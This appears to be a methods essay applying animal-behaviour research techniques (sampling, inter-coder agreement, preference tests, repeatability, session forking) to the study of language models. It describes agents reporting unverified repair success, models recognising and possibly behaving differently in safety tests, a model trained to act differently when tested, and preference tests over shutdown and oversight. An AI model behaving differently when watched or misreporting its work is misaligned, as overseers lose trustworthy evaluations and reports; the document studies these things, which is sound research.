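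Researchers can use scans without identifying individual sessions. If 30 of 200 running sessions are testing at noon and 34 of 210 an hour later, the researcher can estimate the share of session time that goes into testing without knowing whether any session appears in both scans. Scans can also show whether many agents do the same thing at once. But they over-represent long sessions. Suppose 90 one-minute sessions and 10 one-hour sessions start each hour, at evenly spread times. The long sessions are 10 per cent of the total but take up 600 of the 690 session-minutes, so they will make up about 87 per cent of the sessions in a scan. Altmann discusses the same bias for sequences of interaction and points out that sampling from the beginnings of sequences avoids it. With models, this means sampling from a list of session starts.

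Altmann also covers one-zero sampling, in which the observer notes only whether a behaviour occurred at least once in a period, and does not recommend it for any purpose. Safety tests use a very similar method when they report the share of transcripts that contain a given behaviour. Suppose 60 of 100 sessions contain at least one unverified report. If such reports occurred independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a session having none would be e^(−λ), where λ is the average number per session. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives λ ≈ 0.92, or about 92 reports in total. But an agent that has made one unverified report may well build on it and make more, so the 60 sessions could contain hundreds. One-zero scores are more defensible for a behaviour like blackmail, where a single instance matters more than the total, provided that the sessions are about equally long.

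### Coding and checking agreement

Suppose two people independently code 100 segments from the repair agent's transcripts as "unverified report" or "other".

| | B: unverified | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unverified | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A: other | 4 | 78 | 82 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 78 = 88 segments, so their raw agreement is 88 per cent. Much of this would happen by chance, because both of them choose "other" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

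κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the coders had assigned their labels at random but in the same proportions, both would have said "unverified" in 0.18 × 0.14 = 0.0252 of cases and "other" in 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.7052. Chance agreement is therefore 0.7304, and

κ = (0.88 − 0.7304) / (1 − 0.7304) ≈ 0.55.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If B had labelled everything "other", the two coders would still have agreed on 82 segments, but kappa would have been 0. If each coder had used both labels equally often and they had still agreed on 88 segments, kappa would have been 0.76. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare between rare and common behaviours, and it helps to print the whole table. Here it shows that 22 segments were flagged by at least one coder and only 10 by both.

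The coders should then read the twelve segments on which they disagreed. Perhaps in most of them the agent ran a test, changed the code again and then reported success. A counted this as unverified because the final version was untested, while B counted it as verified because the log showed a test. The coders should add "no test run since the last change to the code" to the definition. They should try the new definition on fresh segments, since they have already discussed the old ones.

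Gao and colleagues followed this order. Two of them used 30 sentences to clear up ambiguous definitions. They then independently coded 20 new sentences and reached a kappa of 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the sub-actions. These values are good, but the test was so small that changing one label would move the raw agreement by five percentage points. The sentences also came from research papers, which are probably tidier than an agent's own transcript.

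High agreement between observers doesn't always mean the data are good. Altmann notes that observers agree more easily on one-zero scores because the scores contain less information. If a monkey glances at its mother three times in an interval and one observer misses two of the glances, both observers still record that it glanced. Two coders can also agree perfectly while sharing a mistaken definition.

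### Language models as coders

People can't read millions of transcripts, so researchers increasingly have a language model apply the ethogram. When Gao and colleagues validated this approach, the model's agreement with the main human coder reached a kappa of 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for sub-actions, slightly below the agreement between the two human coders. Their software also gives the model a library of ambiguous passages, with the labels people settled on and the rules behind them.

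Gao and colleagues then coded 100 transcripts from each of three agents. Two of these, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, repair software, yet "executing" made up 29.5 per cent of the labelled passages for SWE-Agent and 17.3 per cent for HyperAgent, while "reasoning" made up 15.7 and 24.0 per cent. A success rate would not show this difference. But because these are shares of a total, more executing lowers the share of everything else, so the figures do not show that SWE-Agent reasons less per task. They add that the two samples may have contained different issues.

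Errors matter most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 segments contain an unverified report, and a model correctly flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and 495 false ones, making the behaviour look almost six times as common as it is. Researchers can check for this by having people code a random sample of the flagged segments and another of the unflagged ones, without seeing the model's labels. This gives both error rates, which the researchers can use to correct the total. The error rates may differ between subjects, for instance if one agent writes more ambiguously than another, so each subject needs its own samples.

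Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second coder, because both runs use the same weights and will tend to misread the same passages. Their agreement mainly shows that the coding is repeatable. A different model is better, though it may make similar errors if it was trained on similar data. A coding model may also follow instructions that appear in a transcript instead of labelling them.

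### Where models differ from animals

Developers can keep every word and command a model produces, so researchers can revise an ethogram and recode the old material, whereas observers of animals usually lose whatever nobody wrote down. Outsiders may still have an incomplete record, since some companies hide or summarise a model's reasoning.

Exact resets let a researcher question a model without disturbing the session under study. For example, the researcher can ask a copy of the repair agent's session why the agent claimed success. The answer is further behaviour to categorise, and the researcher can check it against the log like any other report.

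The natural habitat is harder to replace. Lorenz could watch geese where they live, but the same model may help with homework, repair software overnight and answer requests from other programs. Developers know roughly how common each use is, but outsiders mostly don't, and the mix changes as customers come and go. Altmann distinguished internal from external validity. Keeping laboratory animals in identical cages makes comparisons between them cleaner (internal validity), but whether the findings apply elsewhere (external validity) depends on how closely the cages resemble the animals' normal surroundings. Similarly, a standard test scenario allows a fair comparison between two models, but the rates of behaviour it measures may differ from both models' rates in ordinary use.

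### Subjects that may notice the test

Field researchers often spend weeks near a group of animals until the animals ignore them. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can't get used to an observer in this way, because every test is new to it. The test may also contain clues that it is a test, such as an implausible company or a temptation that is too convenient.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of a 2026 report by Anthropic on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for how often this happens. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal activity suggested that the model was considering that it might be in a test. A separate breakdown by turn found no awareness in 83.0 per cent of turns and unclear signs in 9.4 per cent. Another 6.5 per cent showed awareness only in internal activity, 0.8 per cent only in the text, and 0.3 per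 cent in both. A coder who read only the text would therefore have found awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, compared with 6.8 per cent for the internal measure. The figure for transcripts is higher at least partly because one turn can be enough to count the whole transcript, as in one-zero sampling.

This is no easier with later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rate of test awareness as significant and noted that the model did not always put that awareness into words.

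It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several findings. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that a model's statement that it was in a test had little effect on what it did. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so frequent recognition does not by itself invalidate the results. But Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that behaviour in and outside tests can differ greatly. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

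Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal activity associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while its results on other tests changed little (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the model would also suspect a test when a real user asked for something harmful, and suppressing that suspicion would make the test less realistic.

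Researchers can at least measure how obvious a test is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) combines transcripts from current safety tests with transcripts from real use, and measures both how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. Without the transcripts from real use, a model that called everything a test would get a perfect score. It is also worthwhile to compare behaviour in sessions with and without signs that the model suspects a test, but this doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the scenarios that arouse it may also be the most extreme ones.

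### Behaviour and internal states

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that measurements of a model's internals cannot replace behaviour, because researchers need behaviour to work out what those measurements mean.

Friedman and Duede's main example is belief. To look for beliefs, researchers often train a probe, a small program that receives a model's internal activity and predicts a label. They run the model on sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train the probe to tell the true ones from the false. If the probe also does this accurately on new sentences, they infer that the model represents truth. Friedman and Duede reply that something else, such as what experts widely believe, might fit the labels almost as well.

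A probe that tracks what a model treats as true may still not have found a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to depend on the evidence. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what the subject does. With the repair agent, the researcher might make a faulty repair more harmful without changing the evidence that the repair works. If the agent then stops relying on the repair and runs the tests, it had probably only accepted that the repair worked.

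The argument is stronger against relying on probes alone than against using them at all. Friedman and Duede want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests across many contexts. The internal tools are worth having because, in the Mythos figures, most of the clear signs of awareness never appeared in the text. A sceptic could object that behaviour is ambiguous too. An agent that runs more tests when the stakes rise may be as confident in its repair as before but more careful, so one such experiment would not be conclusive.

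The unexplained result with Claude Opus 4.6 is the same kind of problem, and thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to test. One could give the model harmless tasks in an obviously artificial setting and harmful requests in a realistic one. If the internal activity appears only in the artificial setting, it probably represents suspicion of a test. If it also appears with the harmful requests, and suppressing it there makes the model more willing to help, Anthropic's second explanation becomes more likely.

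## Preference and trade-off tests taken from animal research

Observation can show that an agent rarely runs slow tests, but not what it would do if it had a real alternative. An animal cannot say what it wants, so researchers give it choices and infer its preferences from what it does.

In the simplest design, free choice, the researcher gives the animal two or more options and records which it takes or where it spends its time. This shows the order of the animal's preferences but not their strength, since a hen that always picks straw over sawdust may care very little about the difference. To measure strength, researchers make the animal work for access, for instance by pushing through a weighted door to reach food. In a motivational trade-off, two of the animal's needs conflict. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*,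 mention animals that tolerate more extreme temperatures for more succulent food. An animal that accepts mild but not severe cold for this food seems to be weighing the two rather than following a fixed rule.

### What the tests assume about the subject

All three designs assume that the animal has learned its options, because it can't prefer food behind a door it has never opened. Researchers therefore let it explore first. A language model with no memory of earlier sessions needs to have the options in its context. The prompt can describe them, but the result then depends on how the model interprets the description. In a longer session, the model can instead explore the options before it chooses.

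These tests also assume that the subject has lasting needs. A hungry animal stays hungry until it eats, and a heavy door tires it whatever the researcher intended. A language model starting a new session has not been deprived of anything. Training may still have given it a stable tendency to choose some topics over others, which is enough for a free-choice test. Imposing a real cost is harder. If a prompt says that a room costs 20 coins, the price matters only if the model treats coins as worth keeping.

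The third assumption is that the same animal takes part in each trial. Testing one hen with ten door weights shows how hard that hen will push, whereas testing ten hens with one weight each shows only how hens respond on average. When every trial is a new session of the same model, fatigue and fullness cannot build up across trials. However, the resulting curve then describes the model under a particular prompt, not a trade-off made within a single session.

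### Points against pain

Keeling and colleagues turned the trade-off into a text game. They told the model to pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points, and to get as many points as possible. They also told it that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", with the intensity given either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, picking 2 brought pleasure instead. They ran each version 50 times on each of nine models, all now old. With no pain or pleasure on offer, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs.

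They counted a model as making a trade-off if most of its answers moved away from 3 once the intensity passed a threshold. To find the threshold, they fitted a curve in which the log odds of picking 3 are β₀ + β₁ × intensity. The threshold is the intensity at which this sum is zero and the odds are even, which is −β₀/β₁. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the numerical pain scale, β₁ was −2.79, so each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by about 0.06.

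Four of the nine models made at least one trade-off, but only Cohere's Command R+ did so for both pain and pleasure on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but never to gain pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain however mild. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training explains this, since Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play and said it would not encourage self-harm. Some models also seem to have misread the verbal scale. For example, Command R+ stopped picking 3 as the pain grew, but picked it again when the pain was "excruciating".

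Each session presented one intensity and ended after the model made one choice. The answer was a single digit, so sessions at the same intensity had almost no chance to diverge before the model gave it. The measured preference therefore belongs to the model with that prompt, and Keeling and colleagues would probably not generalise it much further. They argue that testing for robustness across versions of the test presupposes a unified subject, whereas a language model may have separate "pockets of representation" that different wordings reach. If so, a success on one scale is still valid when the model fails on the other, but it predicts little about the other.

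*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used the same game but replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system: reduced computing power, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. Free time was the reward. The study tested eight models on six stakes, making 48 combinations, and ran each combination in 50 separate sessions at each of eleven intensities. Five combinations showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none.

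The first figure is probably too low. A response counted as coherent only if the share of sessions making a given choice moved in the same direction at every step. With 50 random draws per step, even a smooth underlying curve will often show a small reversal. GPT-4o's response to restricted abilities counted as "weak" although its choices shifted by as much as 90 percentage points between intensities. The second figure is easy to misread because Claude Opus 4.1 never varied its choice in four of the six categories. The prompt had told it to maximise points, and a model that always does so is perfectly consistent but makes no trade-off.

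### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to the animal designs by offering the models many choices in each session. They tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first recorded the models' stated preferences by asking each one three open questions about what it would like to discuss, 100 times per question. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI, creativity and language.

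The models then moved through a virtual building with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the assistant:

- **Theme A:** the topics that the model had named
- **Theme B:** coding problems
- **Theme C:** repetitive tasks, such as making lists
- **Theme D:** criticism and belittling remarks

The software shuffled the rooms and letters for every session. It first took the model on a tour, showing it the first 25 words of each letter and asking it for a short description of each room. These descriptions stayed in the context. The model could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and reason. It replied to every letter it read and wrote a diary entry every 30 seconds.

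In the free condition, nothing else happened. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins after its fourth letter, and from then on entering a room cost 20 coins for A, 10 for B or C, and 2 for D. In the reward condition, from the same point, entering a room earned 2 coins for A, 10 for B or C, and 20 for D. Each model had ten sessions per condition, for a total of 90 sessions across all models. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7 because it spent the rest of longer sessions waiting.

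The table gives the average share of letters that came from Theme A, with the lowest and highest session in brackets.

| Model | Free | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% (25–56) | 36% (25–50) | 33% (7–58) |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% (31–77) | 28% (17–42) | 25% (14–38) |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% (20–36) | 27% (17–33) | 19% (9–36) |

With free access, stated preferences matched behaviour well for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4 started with Theme A in nine sessions out of ten, and Sonnet 4 in all ten. Sonnet 3.7 did so in only four, and its Theme A share of 26 per cent is about what random reading would give. When the unpleasant letters paid best, Opus 4 still read slightly more from Theme A than from Theme D (3.6 letters against 3.3 on average), but Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read most from Theme D.

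Tagliabue and Dung describe the link between words and behaviour as a reliable correlation, but they report shares and averages for this experiment. The stated preferences and the choices also came from different sessions, so the agreement is between two samples from the same model. The model may also have favoured Theme A because it offered the most substantial conversation, rather than because its topics matched the model's stated preferences. Adding a room with another model's favourite topics would help separate these explanations.

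The strength of the preference is hard to judge. The paper argues that a tenfold price difference could have pushed visits to Theme A towards zero, so even a 25 per cent share suggests a strong preference. But the price may not have been much of a deterrent, because the coins could buy nothing else and nobody told the models what the coins were for. Of the 28 cost sessions with a recorded final balance, 26 ended with more than half the coins unspent. The shares also include the four letters that each session read before any prices or rewards were introduced. Sonnet 4 read only about ten letters per reward session, so around 40 per cent of them came before there was any reward, and its average understates how much its choices changed afterwards.

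The coins depended on entering a room rather than reading its contents. The same is true in animal studies, where an animal that gets through a weighted door can eat as much as it likes. The coin rule let Sonnet 3.7 collect 1,150 coins on average by going in and out of the Theme D room, mostly without reading anything. Tagliabue and Dung reply that content still mattered to some models. In one session, Opus 4 described its coin collecting as hypocritical and stopped entering rooms.

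Chance could explain the wide ranges in the table. A free session with Opus 4 contained only about 11 letters. If each letter independently had a 42 per cent chance of coming from Theme A, the shares would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 11 points, so these ten sessions give no sign of lasting differences between sessions. Estimating repeatability (the share of variation that lies between subjects) would need a different design. The preference for Theme A is best described as belonging to the model in this environment.

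### The same questions in other words

In their second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung adapted the Ryff scale, a 42-statement questionnaire on human wellbeing that covers matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. The three Claude models and Hermes 3.1 70B, an open model, rated each statement from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 42 to 294. Tagliabue and Dung then repeated the questionnaire with additions that should not affect the answers: the model had to reply in a code block, end its sentences with mathematical symbols, put a flower emoji after every word, rate an unrelated dialogue first, or pretend to dislike cats.

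The scores were not stable. Opus 4 averaged 177.7 with the original wording and between 194.1 and 204.0 with the additions. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210.0 to 253.1 after reading the dialogue. Of the 19 possible comparisons, 16 were statistically significant. Some of these changes matter more than others, since the dialogue was emotional and the dislike of cats was a small piece of role-play. But a code block, which changes only the format, raised Opus 4's average by 26 points.

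The answers fitted together well within each wording but shifted between wordings, which Tagliabue and Dung compare to a radio jumping from one clear station to another. They note that such shifts might support the view that each conversation is a distinct individual. The experiment is poor evidence for that view because each statement went to a new session, so a completed questionnaire combined answers from 42 conversations. Their consistency must have come from the weights and the shared prompt. It could reflect a persona that the same wording brings out in many sessions, but the experiment did not check for this separately.

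### Replications and criticism from 2026

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication of the Theme A result. In its experiments, 20 models from ten providers chose between pairs of tasks and had to carry out the one they chose. The tasks in one experiment were questions, most of them from Quora, but some designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions, often by a wide margin. In another experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long. They picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of similar length, such as writing metaphors.

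The choice is more than a statement because the model has to do the task, but it is unclear whether the work burdens the model, just as it is unclear what value Tagliabue and Dung's coins have. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens as a proxy for effort. They also had to correct for the order of the options. With the Quora questions, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose the option there at least 76 per cent of the time when both options were equally attractive. Each trial contained a single choice, so these are again preferences of models, not of sessions.

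Other work questions whether preferences should be attributed even to the model as a whole. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models during different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would give up for another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that values one thing twice as much as another in one task may therefore not do so in a different task.

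Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, gave eight models the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats: a choice between two outcomes, a prediction of that choice, an exchange rate, and two versions of the points game. After removing what all the models' rankings of the outcomes had in common, 87.6 per cent of the remaining variation depended on the format and 12.4 per cent held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the share that depended on format averaged 28 per cent, so noise does not explain the result.

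The two versions of the points game produced similar rankings (a correlation of 0.86), but the numerical version had almost no correlation with the direct choices (0.01). Some disagreement is expected because one format compares an outcome with points and the other compares it with another outcome, but a coherent set of preferences should still give broadly similar rankings. The exception was the models' differences over human oversight, which held up well across formats.

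Hung's study is a single-author project from a research sprint. Its main analysis leaves out three models, including Claude, because too many of their answers were unusable. Hung planned a behavioural task but did not run it, so the result does not directly test the four rooms. The result is still relevant to Anthropic's promise to question models before retiring them and publish the answers, because asking in several formats would show which answers depend on the wording.

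### One history, two treatments

In all these studies, the treated and untreated choices came from different sessions. Animal researchers can test the same animal with and without a deterrent, but only one after the other, and by the second test the animal may be tired, full or more experienced. One subject cannot be observed under both conditions at once, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

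Forking a session avoids the problem, because one copy can receive the treatment while the other goes without. In Tagliabue and Dung's building, a natural place to fork is just after the fourth letter. Both branches would share the tour, the room descriptions, the letters and the replies. One branch would then receive the announcement of prices, and the other an announcement of similar length saying that the rooms remain free. Without the second announcement, a difference between the branches could come from the interruption rather than the prices.

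The copy has to include the building as well as the text, so both branches need the same room layout and unread letters. Diary prompts should come after a fixed number of actions, because with a 30-second timer, a branch on a faster server would take more actions between prompts. If the questions start with an identical prompt and no earlier conversation, as in the points game, there is no history to fork and new sessions work just as well.

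Suppose an experimenter creates 40 separate histories and forks each into two branches, one with a cost and one without. The outcome is whether the session switches from its current room to the one with the lowest cost. The session switches only in the branch with the cost in 12 histories, and only in the branch without it in 3. In the other 25, the outcome is the same in both branches.

An exact McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses the 15 histories whose branches differ. If the cost had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to differ in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

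p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 15 tosses, and the factor of 2 includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. The 25 matching pairs don't show the direction of the effect, but they count towards its size. The penalty raised the switching rate by (12 − 3) / 40, or 22.5 percentage points.

This is an average over the 40 histories. Each branch is a random draw, so two branches can differ even if the cost has no effect, and we can't conclude that the cost made 12 sessions switch. A session with a 50 per cent chance of switching, with or without the cost, will appear to switch "only with the cost" a quarter of the time.

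Very different populations can produce the same results, as with the hundred sessions that split seventy to thirty. The histories may all be alike, with the cost raising each one's chance of switching from 11.3 to 33.8 per cent. The chance that a history switches only with the cost is then 0.338 × 0.887 ≈ 0.30, and the chance that it switches only without the cost is 0.113 × 0.662 ≈ 0.075. In 40 histories, the expected numbers are 12 and 3. The same numbers would be expected if the histories differed, and the cost always caused a switch in 30 per cent of them, always prevented one in 7.5 per cent and changed nothing in the rest. The effect is 22.5 percentage points for every history in the first case, while in the second it is 100 points for some, minus 100 for a few and zero for most.

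To tell these apart, the experimenter has to continue each history several times in each branch. Suppose one history leads to a switch in 14 of 20 continuations with the penalty and 3 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.13, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.30 to 0.80. The average effect of 0.225 is well below this interval, which is evidence that the penalty had a stronger effect for this history than on average.

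Doing this for all 40 histories takes 1,600 continuations, but they come from only 40 independent histories, so the analysis has to group them by history. If the experimenter tests each history separately at the 5 per cent level, about two will look significant even if the cost affects none of them. The largest estimate will also tend to exaggerate that history's effect, so it is worth checking with a fresh set of continuations from the same fork. If only the average matters, it is usually better to put the same effort into new histories than into more draws from the old ones.

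## Measuring whether sessions, personas and agents differ consistently

Forking one history many times shows how that history responds to a treatment. Forking can also show whether the sessions differed from one another in the first place. Biologists ask the same about animals, such as whether a fish that swims further than another today will also do so next week. They measure this with repeatability, which resolves the seventy-thirty split.

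### Repeatability in animal research

Repeatability is the share of all variation in a behaviour that lies between subjects. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, a guide to the terms of this field, gives the usual formula:

R = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within)).

V(between) is the variance of the subjects' long-run averages, and V(within) is the variance of one subject's measurements around its average. If R is 0, all subjects have the same average, and any measured difference between them is due to chance. If R is 1, each subject does the same thing every time. R is also the expected correlation between two measurements of the same subjects. In *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, a study of wild crickets, the variance in shyness was 0.30 between crickets and 0.90 within them, so R = 0.30 / 1.20 = 0.25.

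When R is clearly above zero, biologists often call this animal personality, meaning only that individuals differ consistently. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) pooled published estimates in a meta-analysis, *The repeatability of behaviour*. The cricket study gives their average as 0.37, which means that a little over a third of the variation was between individuals. According to *The role of individual behavioral traits on fishway passage attempt behavior*, their average was about 0.25 for activity and 0.5 for exploration, and lower for cold-blooded animals than for warm-blooded ones. The choice of behaviours also affected which sex was more repeatable. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* reports that males were more repeatable in the meta-analysis, but that females were more repeatable once Bell and colleagues left out mate preference.

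R also depends on which subjects a study includes. *The timid invasion*, a study of voles and mice, describes R as specific to a population. If a researcher adds a few very bold animals to a group with similar levels of boldness, R rises, even though the original animals are no more consistent than before.

The situation can explain more of the variation in behaviour than the individual's identity does. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, the elephant's identity accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in aggression, and the social event accounted for 27 per cent. For retreating, identity accounted for 1 per cent and the social event for 50 per cent. With language models, the prompt can be the equivalent of the social event.

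### Animals with the same genes

Sessions of one model share the same weights, so the closest animal parallel is a group of clones living in near-identical conditions. If differences in behaviour came only from genes and environment, these clones should all behave alike.

In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred mice together in one large enclosure. It had five levels, with tubes, nesting boxes and toys, and antennas tracked a radio tag in each mouse for three months, according to National Geographic. The researchers calculated each animal's roaming entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its time over the territory. The mice grew less alike as they got older. Those that covered more ground also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus. According to a later review, *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*,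 roaming explained 20 per cent of the variation in new neurons. The review attributes the divergence to the part of the environment that depends on each animal's own behaviour.

The mice could also have pushed one another into different roles. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 such mice with 40 in standard housing. They found that the richer enclosure increased the differences between mice on only some measures.

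Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, removed direct social contact. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. The mothers were sisters from a single brood. From each new brood, the researchers put four fish into separate compartments straight after birth, four after 7 days together and four after 28 days. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a round tank while a camera recorded how far it went in five minutes. Each fish did this four times, on alternate days.

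| Time with siblings | Fish | Repeatability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0.35 | 0.13–0.52 |
| 7 days | 31 | 0.35 | 0.13–0.57 |
| 28 days | 32 | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |

The isolated fish's behaviour was about as repeatable as that of the average animal in the meta-analysis, although Bierbach and colleagues had expected little or no individuality. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect of company. The fish swam further in later trials, and the analysis removed this trend, which would otherwise have counted as variation within each fish.

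Bierbach and colleagues suggest that tiny differences in experience may grow through feedback, or that chance events in development have lasting effects. Later work supports an early origin. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* notes that differences in activity are present on the first day of life. *Born This Way*, which followed 107 clonal fish for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days, concludes that individuality begins before birth.

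That last finding cannot carry over to language models, because two new sessions with the same prompt start in exactly the same state, whereas two newborn fish always differ in something, however carefully they are bred. The mice are a better comparison for what happens after the start, because a session's own output becomes part of the context that shapes its next step.

### Solving the seventy-thirty split

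In the original experiment, each of a hundred sessions wrote some reasoning and then answered A or B, and seventy answered A. The experimenter could not tell from one answer per session whether all the sessions had the same chance of answering A or some favoured A and others B. To find out, the experimenter forks each session into two copies just before the answer and samples one answer in each, so neither copy contains the other's answer.

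A session that answers A with probability p gives two matching answers with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If every session has p = 0.7, the share of pairs that agree is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If p is 0 or 1 in every session, all pairs agree.

Between these extremes, agreement depends on the variance of p across sessions, V. With an average of 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.58 + 2V. The total variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and V is the part of it that lies between sessions, so R = V / 0.21. Putting the two together gives

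R = (agreement − 0.58) / 0.42.

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the two copies in place of the two coders.

| Sessions | V | Pairs that agree | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.7 | 0 | 58% | 0 |
| Half have p = 0.9, half p = 0.5 | 0.04 | 66% | 0.19 |
| Half are settled (seven on A for every three on B), half have p = 0.7 | 0.105 | 79% | 0.5 |
| All are settled, 70% on A and 30% on B | 0.21 | 100% | 1 |

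All four populations produce seventy A's and thirty B's on average, and the second draw distinguishes them. But many other mixtures also give 79 per cent, including one in which p varies smoothly from session to session. Ten draws from each session would show the shape of the spread in p as well as its size.

A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. If 79 of them agree, a 95 per cent interval for R runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. If the sessions are all alike, about 48 to 68 pairs can agree by chance alone. An experimenter would therefore usually fail to detect the differences between sessions in the table's second population, where 66 pairs agree on average.

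In the safety example, B meant helping an engineer hide a fault. If a session has helped once and the experimenter returns to the fork and samples again, the chance of a refusal is 70 per cent if R is 0, 35 per cent if R is 0.5, and zero if R is 1. At 0.5, a developer would have some reason to look for what the helpful sessions have in common, but shutting those sessions down would not remove the problem.

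The experimenter can also move the fork. Before the first word of reasoning, all sessions are identical and R is 0. If the copies split halfway through and each finishes the reasoning, R measures how much the first half determines the answer. The true value of R can only stay the same or rise as the fork moves later, because a longer context includes everything in the shorter one. Suppose R is 0.1 after the first paragraph and 0.8 after the second. Most sessions' answers are then settled in the second paragraph, so a researcher who wants to know why should read that paragraph first.

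### How sessions come to differ

If all sessions receive the same prompt and the answer is the first thing each one produces, every session has the same p. R is then zero by construction, no matter how often the answers disagree, and running more sessions with this design cannot reveal individuality.

The exception is a provider that treats sessions differently, for example by sending some requests to a newer version of the model or by inserting the date or notes about the user into a hidden prompt. Before attributing a difference to the sessions themselves, the experimenter can test for this by drawing several first-token answers from each server or account. If answers from one server or account agree with one another more than with the rest, something about the service differs.

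Sessions really differ if earlier text, such as reasoning or a long conversation, has already made them diverge. The experimenter often creates the variation between personas. Suppose half the sessions get a cautious persona that answers A 90 per cent of the time, and the other half get a bold one that answers A 50 per cent of the time. R across all sessions is 0.19. With more extreme personas, at 99 and 41 per cent, the average is still 70 per cent but R is 0.40. The experimenter has raised R by choosing different prompts, much as adding a few very bold animals to a study would.

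If the sessions also reason before answering, the experimenter has three sources of variation to separate. Suppose the total variance of 0.21 consists of 0.04 between personas, 0.06 between sessions with the same persona, and 0.11 between draws from the same session. The persona then accounts for 19 per cent of the variation, the session's own history for 29 per cent and the final draw for 52 per cent. Estimating these shares requires several personas, several sessions per persona and at least two draws per session. An experimenter who runs only one session per persona cannot separate the persona's influence from the influence of what that session happened to write.

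Persistent agents that start as exact copies also begin with an R of zero, and can diverge as their memories fill with different notes. To measure this, the experimenter copies each agent several times, including its memory, and asks the copies the question instead of the original. Repeating the procedure a month later shows whether the differences last. Lasting differences are closer to what biologists mean by personality than agreement among copies on a single day.

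### Consistency that comes from the transcript

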